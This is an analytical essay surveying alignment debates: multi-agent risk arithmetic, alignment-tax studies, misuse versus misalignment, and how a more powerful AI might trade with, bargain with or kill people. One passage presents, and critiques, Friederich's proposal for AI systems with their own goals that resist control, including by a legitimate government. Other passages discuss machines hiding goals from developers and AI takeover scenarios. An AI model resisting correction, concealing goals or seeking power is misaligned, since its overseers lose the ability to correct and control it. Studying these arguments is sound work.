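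The researchers' evidence comes from debates between language models on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and the exploitation of the Earth. In one group, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models, including ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other group consisted of open models, two of which had instructions to argue for aggressive or extreme positions. The researchers used software to sort the comments by meaning and detect when a model changed its opinion. The open models' comments formed more than 12 clusters of opinion, compared with at most five for the commercial models. The open models also changed their opinions more often. The researchers conclude that managed misalignment can make a group of AI systems more resilient.

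The debates give little support to that conclusion. Two models in the open group had orders to be extreme, which could by itself explain some of the extra variety. Nothing was at stake, and no model had to stop another from doing harm. The researchers value openness to influence, but a model that would drop a harmful plan after hearing good arguments might also adopt one after hearing bad arguments. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the extreme ones. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the results may not apply to current systems.

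### Safety in numbers

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also claim that the probability of every agent turning harmful at once falls exponentially as the number of agents grows. This is true if the agents are independent. If each of five agents has a 0.1 probability of being harmful, the probability that all five are harmful is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and this rises with the number of agents.

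The risk depends on how many harmful agents it takes to do the damage. If any honest agent can expose a lie, the lie succeeds only when all five are harmful. If the agents decide by majority vote, at least three must be harmful, which has a probability of about 0.009. If a single agent could shut down a power grid, a city that replaced one such agent with five would raise its risk from 0.1 to 0.41.

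A supporter of competing agents would answer that the other four could stop the harmful one. How good would they have to be at it? If they stop each harmful agent with probability *s*, independently of the others, the city's risk is

1 − (1 − 0.1 × (1 − s))⁵

This is below 0.1 only if *s* is above about 0.79, so five agents are safer than one only if they stop at least about four attacks in five. Defenders might manage that against a slow fraud that leaves records, but it would be much harder against an attack that took seconds and did damage nobody could undo. The doctor's advisers avoid this problem because she makes the decision, and one honest adviser can correct the others before she acts.

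The agents may not be independent either. Suppose each still has a 0.1 probability of being harmful overall, but with probability 0.01 a shared fault in training makes all five harmful. Otherwise they fail independently.

| | All five harmful | At least three harmful | At least one harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.41 |
| Agents that may share a fault | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.39 |

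The shared fault makes it a thousand times more likely that all five are harmful. Adding more agents would barely help, because the probability that all of them are harmful cannot fall below 0.01.

Different AI systems probably share some flaws. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues say that similarities between the commercial models may come from shared biases in their training data. Grok and Mistral agreed with ChatGPT and Llama more often than with Gemini, and the researchers suggest that their training sources might overlap. Shared training could also make agents worse at catching one another's errors, since a model may miss an error that it would have made itself. Two systems built from different data by different methods would therefore provide more reliable checks than ten copies of one system.

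### Aligned systems that do harm together

Misaligned advisers might together serve a person well, but Großmann argues that aligned ones can also together serve people badly, because a group of systems that are each aligned is not necessarily aligned as a group. He expects the same problem to recur at each larger scale, when groups of AI systems deal with people, institutions and changing incentives.

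He cites several experiments. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents, all built from models trained to follow the written principles for Anthropic's Claude. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively but did worse on ethical criteria. De Marzo and colleagues studied agents that each began with their own opinion, and found that pressure to conform could drive a whole population to the opposite opinion. Bajaj and colleagues found that changing the order in which agents interacted could substantially alter the group's decision, even with the same models and instructions.

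Großmann admits that none of these studies shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The agents may already have had faults that the group only exposed. The experiments therefore support testing agents in groups as well as individually more than they support the claim that perfect alignment would be insufficient.

His examples from ordinary life make the stronger claim more plausible. Many institutions work only because using them takes effort. Suppose a council plans a road, and 3,000 residents each ask an AI assistant to write an objection. Every assistant does exactly what its user wants and writes a careful, truthful letter that takes an official an hour to answer. Answering them all would take one official well over a year, and urgent applications would have to wait.

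Even if an assistant with good values considered the other people who need the council's time, it could do little by itself. If only one assistant held back, the council would still have 2,999 letters, and that assistant's user would have lost her say. The residents could all agree to send fewer letters, but no single assistant can make that agreement for the rest. The theorems about competing advisers do not cover this case because they deal with a single user, or with many users who want the same thing. The council could solve most of the problem by accepting joint objections or limiting the length of each letter, without any change to the assistants' values.

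## What alignment may cost in ability and in protection against misuse

The assistants that overwhelmed the council with letters caused trouble only because there were thousands of them, but some critics think full alignment would be a mistake even in a single AI system. One objection is that an aligned AI cannot solve some problems, because the abilities it would need are the ones that make it unsafe. Another is that an AI that fully serves its controllers will serve bad ones as faithfully as good ones. These objections are in tension, since a criminal cannot use an ability that the AI lacks.

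### Abilities that also permit harm

Minai thinks people cannot have a generally intelligent machine that is both fully aligned and useful. A safe machine would need what he calls safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency. A useful one would need performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity, imagination and the motivation to pursue goals it sets for itself. His argument goes roughly like this:

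1. People cannot specify a goal so completely that they exclude every harmful way of reaching it, and they cannot foresee every situation a machine will meet.
2. A machine that does hard tasks in the real world must therefore choose many of its own sub-goals and methods, which requires the performance attributes.
3. These attributes also enable it to deceive, disobey and do harm.
4. So a useful machine has to give up some safety and cannot be perfectly aligned.

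He thinks this applies even to a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant, which would need every performance attribute on his list to avoid bad choices and constant requests for instructions. He also expects the danger to grow, because a machine that keeps learning could dilute or discard the good behaviour it left the factory with.

The list of necessary attributes is probably too long. It includes lifelong learning, for example, but today's language models learn little from experience after release, and programmers still find them very useful. The claim that a machine needs some autonomy to do difficult work is much more plausible.

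But autonomy conflicts with alignment only if alignment means obedience. A disobedient agent may still be intent-aligned, like the guide dog that refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Suppose a nursing home attendant stops handing out pills, against instructions, to help a resident who is choking. She chose this goal herself, but her employer would want her to pursue it.

Deception is more serious than disobedience, but Minai infers what a machine would do from what it could do. An anaesthetist can kill a patient far more easily than a hospital porter can, but we don't conclude that she means her patients less well. Minai wants machines to have an "aligned disposition", and he does not show that an able machine cannot have one. Greater ability increases the harm that a bad disposition could do, and continued learning could change a good one. These are reasons to check able machines more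 carefully, but they do not show that a less aligned machine would be more useful.

For that to follow, making a machine better behaved would have to make it less able. Researchers have tested this on language models.

### Random numbers, games and poems

A language model that has only learned to predict text is called a *base model*. It can continue almost any piece of writing but is an unreliable assistant. Developers then train it to follow instructions, give answers that people like and refuse dangerous requests. Researchers usually call all of this training alignment, although pleasing people and refusing their requests are very different goals. The *alignment cost*, often called the alignment tax, is the ability or variety that a model loses during this training.

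*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four versions that had received such training. One was Meta's own, and the other three used a public recipe called Tulu. Of those three, one learned by imitating example answers, one learned from comparisons between better and worse answers, and one combined both methods with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives scores for them.

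The researchers asked each model to pick a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 usable answers per model. Even the base models chose 7 most often, but their choices were fairly uniform. The trained versions strayed from a uniform spread by roughly ten times as much, or more. When asked for ten numbers in a row, the base models most often gave three repeats, as a truly random process does, while the trained versions most often gave none, a mistake people also make.

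Predictability is a disadvantage in some games. Suppose a woman plays rock-paper-scissors and chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time. An opponent who knows this will always play paper, so she will lose 50% of the rounds and win 25%, a net score of −25. West and Potts matched their models against a program that could see the probability of each move. They also had the models play hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, where a perfectly random player wins six rounds in seven. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost for the larger models.

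| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, imitation | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, comparisons | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

All the trained versions did worse than the base model, some by much more than others. In rock-paper-scissors, training by imitation lowered performance by about 6 points, and Meta's recipe lowered it by 35. A model can also avoid the problem by running a program that generates random numbers, so these results do not show that aligned systems must play such games badly.

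Poetry has no such easy fix. The researchers had the base model and two trained versions write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones, and asked people to compare them in pairs. People judged the base model's poem the most original on all four subjects but never the most pleasant. Their overall preferences matched pleasantness much more closely than originality, and the base model's poems typically ranked near the bottom. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only four contests.

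It does point to a likely cause. Raters who prefer pleasant poems will teach a model to write them, just as users' ratings taught the chatbot to flatter. If a poet asks for a startling poem and gets a pleasant one, the assistant is badly aligned with her intentions, even if its developers call it aligned. She might do better with the base model, which hasn't been trained to be helpful, if she is willing to discard a lot of bad poems. In her case the less aligned model is more useful, but only because the other was trained to satisfy raters whose tastes differ from hers.

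West and Potts leave open whether a model must become more predictable to gain the skills that training improves. They note that becoming more predictable may make a model safer, since unpredictable strategies are most useful in competition, which may involve deception.

### Similar answers from different models

Users may lose more if all models become alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots. They put 100 of these to more than 70 models and took 50 answers to each request from each model. Software converted every answer into a list of numbers and scored how similar each pair was, with 1 as the highest score. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on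 the pair of models. When asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the developer Qwen gave the same motto.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that much of this similarity is unremarkable. Two metaphors about time will resemble each other even if one compares time to a river and the other to a thief. It is therefore fairer to compare a score of 0.8 with the scores of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. The score looks alarming only when compared with the score of about 0.1 for answers to unrelated requests. The researchers identified pairs of answers with different ideas in two ways, using a language model that read the answers and a program that grouped them by their numerical representations.

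| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's pairs, sampled with a setting meant to increase variety | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to the grouping program | 61% | 32% |

Some excess similarity remains after this test. Nobody knows whether human answers would be more varied, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a small set of human answers but gave up because they suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

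Neither study compares models before and after alignment training, so we can't tell from them how much of the similarity that training causes. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training text, memorisation and alignment as possible causes. They also had 25 people rate each answer, and found that the scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, matched people's ratings less closely when people considered the answers about equally good. Training on such scores could contribute to the similarity by pushing a model towards one answer when several would do, but this would be an error in the scoring rather than a drawback of good behaviour.

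Newer models still tend to give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, some of them from 2026, for metaphors on twelve subjects and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of answers that used the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, excluding answers that were hard to classify. The models can evidently vary their answers more than they do by default. However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were good.

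### Reasoning before and after safety training

The evidence that alignment can reduce ability is more direct for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes training such a model in two stages. The first improved its reasoning but made it less safe, and safety training then restored its safety while reducing its reasoning ability somewhat. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Huang and colleagues, who ran the experiment, used two sets of safety examples, and the set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more.

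*SAVeR²* (2026), which presents a training method meant to avoid this loss, measures it as

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it

and counts no tax if the score stays the same or rises. Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100 before safety training and 74 afterwards. The tax is 6 points. But if the model refused four of the problems because they mentioned dangerous chemicals, its reasoning may have got worse on only two. The score alone cannot tell us which kind of loss has occurred.

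The loss of ability seems to depend largely on how developers train the model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which safety examples with shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability, and a method that freezes the parts of a model most important to its reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding alignment data at the start, while a model is still learning to predict text, had only a marginal effect on general ability. Minai similarly recommends that machines learn values from the beginning.

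None of these methods reliably eliminates the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that merging models, the most successful remedy in an earlier comparison, still left a slight loss, and it even defines this "tax" as inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, concludes that the evidence does not justify that assumption. The later conclusion is safer, because a loss under every method tried so far is weak evidence about untried methods.

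*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. This shows that good reasoning and a good safety record can go together, though these models might have reasoned even better without safety training.

### Lost abilities and refused requests

Some people need a model to portray bad behaviour. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters of varying moral quality. The models portrayed villains less faithfully than good characters and had the most trouble portraying deceit, manipulation and selfishness. Skill in general conversation did not reliably predict skill at playing villains. The paper attributes the weaker villain portrayals to a conflict with safety training.

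If training a model not to deceive its users also makes it worse at inventing deceitful characters, the model has generalized too broadly from that training. An actor who plays Iago does not deceive the audience, and a model that writes a convincing liar for a novelist does not deceive her. If she asks for a convincing liar and the model gives her a feeble one, it has failed to do what she wanted. A training method that taught the difference between lying and writing about a liar would not need to weaken this ability.

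It is also unclear whether such a model has lost the ability or only avoids using it. *EvalSafetyGap* discusses the hypothesis that some alignment training changes what a model refuses more readily than what it knows. Researchers have traced refusals in certain models to a few localised components. This suggests that abilities can survive the training, but does not show that they always do.

Developers can also put safeguards around a model instead of changing the model itself. The AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's standard safeguards off, so the same model can be more or less restricted depending on who uses it. A developer could let a security firm search its own software for weaknesses while refusing the same request from the public, and the model would still have the ability. None of these experiments comes close to showing that aligned systems cannot solve some problem,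 because that would require showing that no training method preserves the ability to solve it and that no safeguard could give access to the people who need it solved.

Misuse is more of a worry when alignment training leaves a model's abilities intact. If a model can still plan a cyberattack but declines to, anyone who gets past the refusal can use it to plan one. A model that had lost this ability in training would be safer if criminals got hold of it.

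### Serving the wrong people

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) describes a dilemma about machines that surpass people at practically all intellectual work. If such a machine is misaligned, it may take power from humanity to pursue its own goals. If it is aligned with its operators, they can use it to take power themselves, perhaps by manipulating a population into accepting them as leaders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that anyone can be trusted with a machine like that.

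One response is to deny that a misaligned AI would seize power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss Sharadin's argument that enormous power is not generally worth more to an AI than moderate power, since gaining it has drawbacks and specialised methods may serve a goal better. They reply that a takeover might have only minor drawbacks for a sufficiently superior AI. A goal with no limit in time or space, such as maximising pleasure, also gives more reason to gather resources than a goal such as having fun tonight. And an AI could seek power alongside more direct methods, just as people look after their health in other ways even though they need water most. They claim only that the danger is credible, since proving that an AI would seize power would take much more evidence.

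They also think that, with luck, people might avoid both disasters, and that some ways of aligning an AI need not make misuse easier. But they argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements we can foresee, probably do make it easier, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is a better tool for anyone who can instruct it.

The philosopher Simon Friederich thinks the danger from aligned AI lasts longer than the danger from misaligned AI. Misalignment is most dangerous while people are learning to build aligned AI, and the risk falls sharply if they succeed. But people can misuse aligned AI for as long as it exists. If each year there is a 1% chance that whoever controls it will abuse it catastrophically, the chance of at least one such abuse over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

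A country could try to lower the yearly risk with laws about who may use AI systems and for what. Friederich expects such laws to be fragile if the systems always try to do what their operators want. A leader who broke these laws would meet no resistance from the systems, just as a general meets none from an army that is loyal to him rather than to the constitution.

### Friederich's alternative

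He therefore suggests, tentatively, that democracies should aim for machines that are not intent-aligned with anyone. These machines would support human welfare and respect human rights, but they would have enough goals of their own to resist control by any individual. People would broadly accommodate the machines' preferences, which might include certain kinds of art or certain rules for markets, and the machines would contribute to people's well-being. He calls this arrangement symbiosis.

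Friederich models this on institutions. Universities have their own norms, such as organised scepticism, that make it harder for a powerful person to use them for his own purposes. A constitutional court can rule against the government that appointed its judges. Friederich doesn't think the machines would have to belong to the state, since both public and private companies have supplied electricity well.

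If misuse is the larger danger, he opposes building obedient machines first and freeing them later, because their owners would be reluctant to give up so much power. If misalignment is the larger danger, he would rather slow development. He also thinks that developers who insist on complete alignment give a machine a reason to hide any goal they might dislike, and he compares this with a finding that children lie more in punitive schools. Developers who rejected only dangerous goals might hear about more of the harmless ones, but a machine with a dangerous goal would still have just as much reason to hide it.

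Friederich objects to making an operator the alignment target, so his proposal is less of a case against alignment than it sounds. Machines that promote welfare and respect rights are already largely value-aligned, and he accepts that some people would call them aligned. Such machines might be even harder to build than obedient ones, because their developers would have to instil good independent goals and could not rely on obedience to make up for mistakes.

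Friederich's machines would also have to decide whom to resist. If a newly elected government ordered changes to their goals and they wrongly concluded that it had stolen the election, they would resist the people entitled to correct them. They would lack some of the corrigibility that Carlsmith relies on when an AI's values are wrong.

Friederich mentions that people might reach this arrangement by accident, if developers try to align AI, avoid a catastrophe and end up with machines that have peculiar preferences and dislike being controlled. This is possible, but a failed attempt at alignment could just as well produce machines that resist everyone, including the people who want to protect rights. People would also lack the reasons for confidence that a careful design might give them.

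### Changing the alignment target

A more modest answer to misuse is to align AI with its users only within limits. Under the four-party standard in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, an AI that helps its owner overthrow a government is misaligned, even if it serves him faithfully, because it favours him over society. On this view, the argument about bad controllers is an argument against aligning AI with its controller alone and for alignment that also protects society.

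This answer also has drawbacks. An AI that refuses criminals has to recognise them, and a request for instructions on opening a safe could come from a burglar or a locksmith. If the AI refuses both, the locksmith loses legitimate help. Training an AI to serve society also shifts power to its developer, who decides what that means and, if dishonest, could train it to favour himself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore put much of their hope in good governance. They also recommend making AI systems harder to subvert and using controls that would work even if an AI's aims were bad.

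### The alignment paradox

Better alignment may make a model easier to subvert. West and Aydin (2024) argue in *The AI Alignment Paradox* that a model must distinguish good behaviour from bad to behave well, and that the more sharply it does so, the easier its behaviour is to reverse. Suppose a library mixes its reliable medical books with its quack ones. A vandal who wants readers to find only the quack ones would have to study every shelf. If a librarian separates and labels the two kinds, the vandal only has to swap the labels. Similarly, once training has isolated the distinction between good and bad behaviour from everything else a model has learned, an attacker may be able to reverse that distinction and leave the model's other abilities intact.

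This opinion article claims only that better alignment may have this effect. It gives no reason to prefer a badly aligned model, which regularly gives users bad advice even when nobody has tampered with it. Whether better alignment is worth the risk depends on how often people tamper with models, so the paradox matters most for models that anyone can download and alter. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can guard against such changes, although people can still try to trick the model with carefully written requests.

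### How much alignment misuse requires

If alignment makes an AI more useful to bad people, partial alignment may still be enough for them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that misuse requires only enough alignment for the purpose, and that this amount depends on the context. Suppose a fraudster tells an AI to write 100,000 letters to pensioners, and it ignores one instruction in ten. He can still send 90,000. A hospital could not use an AI that ignored one prescription in ten, but the fraudster can tolerate this kind of fault because his victims suffer from most of his mistakes.

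Other crimes need more reliable AI. Suppose a general plans a coup with the help of fifty AI agents, and each has a 5% chance of exposing him. If the agents decide independently, the chance that at least one exposes him is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. But if all fifty are copies of one model and always decide alike, the chance is only 5%. Imperfect alignment protects people from this coup only if the agents differ from one another and their faults happen to make them willing to report the general. Agents that disobey him for reasons of their own might carry on with the coup and keep the power themselves.

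## Whether a more powerful AI with other aims would trade with people or care for them

AI agents that seized power and kept it would not have to obey anyone. People would be safe only if the agents had some reason of their own to leave them unharmed. The agents might want something people can sell, they might lose less by settling than by fighting, or they might care about people a little. Any of these reasons could make an AI benign even if it did not share human values.

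### Comparative advantage

A country can gain from trading with another that is worse at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| Hours to make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
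| Total hours without trade | 26 | 50 |
| Total hours with trade | 25 | 45 |

Sylvania is slower at both jobs, but it gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. In the time each country takes to make one hot dog, Sylvania could make 1.5 buns and Freedonia could make 2.25. If Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, both countries get what they want in less time. Economists call this the law of comparative advantage.

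The law of comparative advantage implies that even if AI becomes better than people at everything, someone could still gain by hiring a person at some wage, but that wage might be too low to live on. Suppose a woman translates two pages an hour and an AI translates twenty. While AI systems are scarce, an hour of AI time might earn £200 in drug research. Using that hour for translation would then cost £10 a page, so an hour of her work is worth £20. Now suppose developers run more copies until an hour of AI time costs only £1. A page then costs 5p, and nobody will pay her more than 10p an hour.

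Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* describes the optimistic case, in which a radiologist keeps the work that needs human judgement because the AI's computing time could instead be used to diagnose thousands of other scans. It adds that the law of comparative advantage does not determine how the two sides will divide the gains. *Comparative advantage and AI*, a forum post, objects that AI will not stay scarce, since developers can keep adding copies. The post also points out that people need food, space and oxygen however little they earn.

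The woman could lose her land as well as her wage. Suppose she rents a field that grows £2,000 worth of food a year, and an AI could earn £200,000 a year by covering it with solar panels. The AI can outbid her without breaking any law. If she owned the field, she could sell it and live well on the money, unless the AI could take it without paying. According to a comment on *Comparative advantage and AI*, the economist Noah Smith accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AI for land and electricity.

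The law of comparative advantage also implies only that trading is better than not trading. A much stronger party could do even better by taking what it wants. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in America, who could profit more from taking Native Americans' land than from trading with them. The forum post also claims that Europeans did not trade much with Native Americans. One commenter calls this wildly mistaken, citing the fur trade and the use of Native American shell beads as legal currency in Massachusetts. If the commenter is right, the example is more worrying, because extensive trade did not stop Europeans from taking the land.

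### Would people be like ants?

People who expect that a more powerful AI would not trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't because we can't communicate with them. Ants could do many jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, or leaving the kitchen. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar. Grace guesses that such a colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour. We can't force ants to do this work, and we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. They may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for five minutes. AI systems can talk to people, so communication would not be an obstacle to trade between us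 and them.

A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly argues that people can't offer mosquitoes a deal, even though supplying them with stored animal blood in return for never biting anyone might be cheaper than exterminating them.

The post replies that even with language, ants would be too stupid to follow most instructions, and that people might be equally unable to understand what a superintelligence wanted. This does not answer Grace's point that useful agreements can be very simple. An ant would need few concepts to understand "go over there and we won't kill you", and both sides would gain from the deal.

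A better reply is that people cannot make ants, or robots as small and cheap as ants. If they could, they would have no reason to hire the colony, even if the ants could talk. Soares makes the same argument about AI and people in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which he wrote partly in response to Grace. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI could take people apart and use the material to make better trading partners. He thinks people still keep cows largely because they can't yet turn the same matter into something more useful. Horses understood their drivers well enough to work for them, but their numbers still fell sharply after the invention of the car.

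Grace accepts that people will probably become less useful to AI than ants could be to us. But she argues that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, because people might keep some niche jobs for a while. Her argument shows that a large difference in power does not by itself prevent trade. But trade would protect people only as long as their work was worth more to the AI than the resources that keep them alive.

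### Settling instead of fighting

People with little to sell might still keep their property if taking it would cost too much. The researcher Matthew Barnett imagines AI systems that live under the same laws as people, work for wages and buy what they want. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An attempt to take over the world may fail, and the plotters risk discovery and punishment, especially if they need many allies.
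2. War destroys wealth, so well-informed opponents can usually find a settlement that both prefer.
3. Highly skilled AI systems can get rich legally, so they have less to gain from violence.
4. They also benefit from stable laws. Newer models will eventually surpass them, so they have reason not to establish that the strong may rob the obsolete.
5. AI systems with different values would therefore mostly respect people's property, and people could live on their investments and welfare payments.

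Barnett allows that AI systems may need some inclination to compromise and avoid violence, but he denies that they need to share human goals. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* raises the question of how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour. In Barnett's scenario they would rely on welfare, and would therefore depend on AI systems remaining willing to pay for it or governments remaining willing to make them pay.

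Suppose people and AI systems dispute 100 units of wealth. If the AI systems would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 10 units, the AI systems can expect 50 units from war and people can expect 30. Both sides would prefer any division that gives each of them more than this, such as 60 for the AI systems and 40 for people. Now suppose the AI systems would win with probability 0.99 and lose only 1 unit in the fighting. They can expect 98 units from war, so they have no reason to accept a settlement that leaves people more than 2. Both sides would still prefer some settlement to war, but people would get a much smaller share. Two per cent of a vast economy could be plenty to live on, but the AI systems would have no reason to leave people even that if they were sure to win and fighting cost them nothing.

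Barnett says his case is stronger if no small group can take over the world. That condition may fail if one AI improves so quickly that it leaves all its rivals behind. It may also fail if conspirators' accomplices are all copies of one model, as they could be in the general's coup, because the conspirators might then need few independent allies.

Rival AI systems could also make deals with one another that exclude people. A commenter on Soares's post points out that the colonial powers constantly fought each other but still conquered other peoples. Another replies that AI systems will not necessarily find it easier to coordinate with one another than with people. That may be true, particularly if people have capable AI systems of their own. But people's safety would then depend on which alliances form, and people may have less and less to offer an ally.

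The prospect of becoming obsolete gives AI systems a weaker reason to respect people's property than Barnett suggests. Young workers may support pensions partly because they expect to be old one day, but no AI expects to become human. If AI systems feared their successors, they could agree to protect obsolete machines but not people.

A settlement also has to hold when the balance of power changes. Suppose the AI systems' chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.99 within a year. If they accept a settlement worth 60 units now, they could expect 98 from breaking it next year. They might keep their word if other powerful agents would punish them for breaking it. If nobody could punish them, people would have reason to distrust the agreement from the start and might try to shut the systems down while that was still possible. Knowing this, the systems would have reason to strike first.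 *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites Totschnig's argument that even a brief period in which each side can harm the other could push them into war.

Barnett's argument is therefore most convincing for a period when many AI systems depend on human institutions and none can safely defy them. It gives people good reason to make that period last, but it does not show that AI systems would still respect people's property once they no longer needed those institutions.

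### Caring a little

An AI with nothing to gain or fear from people might still spare them if it had to give up almost nothing to do so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI could take nearly all of the rest and leave people with the sunlight they have now.

Yudkowsky replies that an AI will not do something merely because it would lose little by doing it. Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to about $77 of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, but that doesn't mean Arnault will give you $77. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose a little energy by leaving a gap for Earth, and would leave one only if it wanted something on Earth to have light. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI to be content with less energy, because developers would keep looking for something more ambitious. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that went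 to the woods with one solar panel and left everyone alone, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another.

The comparison refutes the claim that people are safe simply because the solar system is large, and Yudkowsky says he intends nothing more by it. He agrees that keeping people alive would take few of an AI's resources. The bodies of everyone alive use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily spare the energy.

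The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that even a very weak preference for keeping people alive would be enough for an AI to spare them, because doing so would take so few resources. In a comment on Soares's post, he guesses that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. An AI willing to give up a millionth of its resources for them would therefore let them live. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would spend far more on many goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods that people are fairly sure don't exist.

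He argues elsewhere that humans, the only highly intelligent species we know of, care at least slightly about weaker creatures. AI systems learn from human writing, and their preferences will probably also be a mixture from many sources. The more varied the mixture, the more likely it is to include some concern for the people who built them. Training might not remove a concern so weak that it rarely affected performance.

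The human example is encouraging, but it is only one example, and evolution shaped people in very different conditions. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He adds that an indifferent AI would have a further reason to kill people, because they might build another superintelligence to compete with it. Christiano replies that a powerful AI could guard against this using much less than a trillionth of its resources. He is more worried about AI systems that are still weak, or that are fighting one another. A delay of a few days would make almost no difference to an AI without rivals, but during a war it could deprive the AI of most of what it stood to win.

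This makes it harder to rely on both compromise and slight care. Several competing AI systems might prevent any one of them from taking over, as Barnett hopes. But without effective laws, the competition may also prevent each of them from showing people even a small kindness.

### Estimates of how many people would die

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took effectively all power by means other than agreements that they largely kept. His figures therefore do not cover the peaceful society that Barnett describes. He estimates that about half of the people alive would die on average, with a 25% chance that everyone would.

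| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AI wants to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | Not given, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

If industry grew fast enough, it could make Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay this expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. He puts the chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive at 85%. They might care about people, or others might reward them for sparing people. Those others could include aliens they met later or, in what is called acausal trade, distant civilisations they never met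 but whose response they could predict.

Greenblatt gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI systems might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, or they might be in an industrial race in which none of them could risk falling behind. They might also never get round to acting on the motive, since people and organisations almost never carry out tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, even when these would take few resources. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a chance of about 70% that a motive exists and is sufficient, which leaves about 30% that it doesn't exist or isn't sufficient. Greenblatt lowers this to the 25% in the table after small adjustments for AI systems that care much more about people or don't want to expand quickly.

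A slight motive would offer less protection during the takeover. An AI that was barely strong enough to win might release a disease or carry out a threat because it had no safer way to succeed. Failed attempts could also kill many people. A more powerful AI might be able to take control with few deaths, and might want some human allies for a time.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative. A commenter who accepts the outline of his argument gives AI systems only a 10% to 15% chance of caring even a little. Using that figure instead of 85% lowers the chance that a motive exists and is sufficient from about 70% to about 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is useful mainly for showing where people disagree, and it gives little support for confidence in either survival or extinction.

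### Survival and living well

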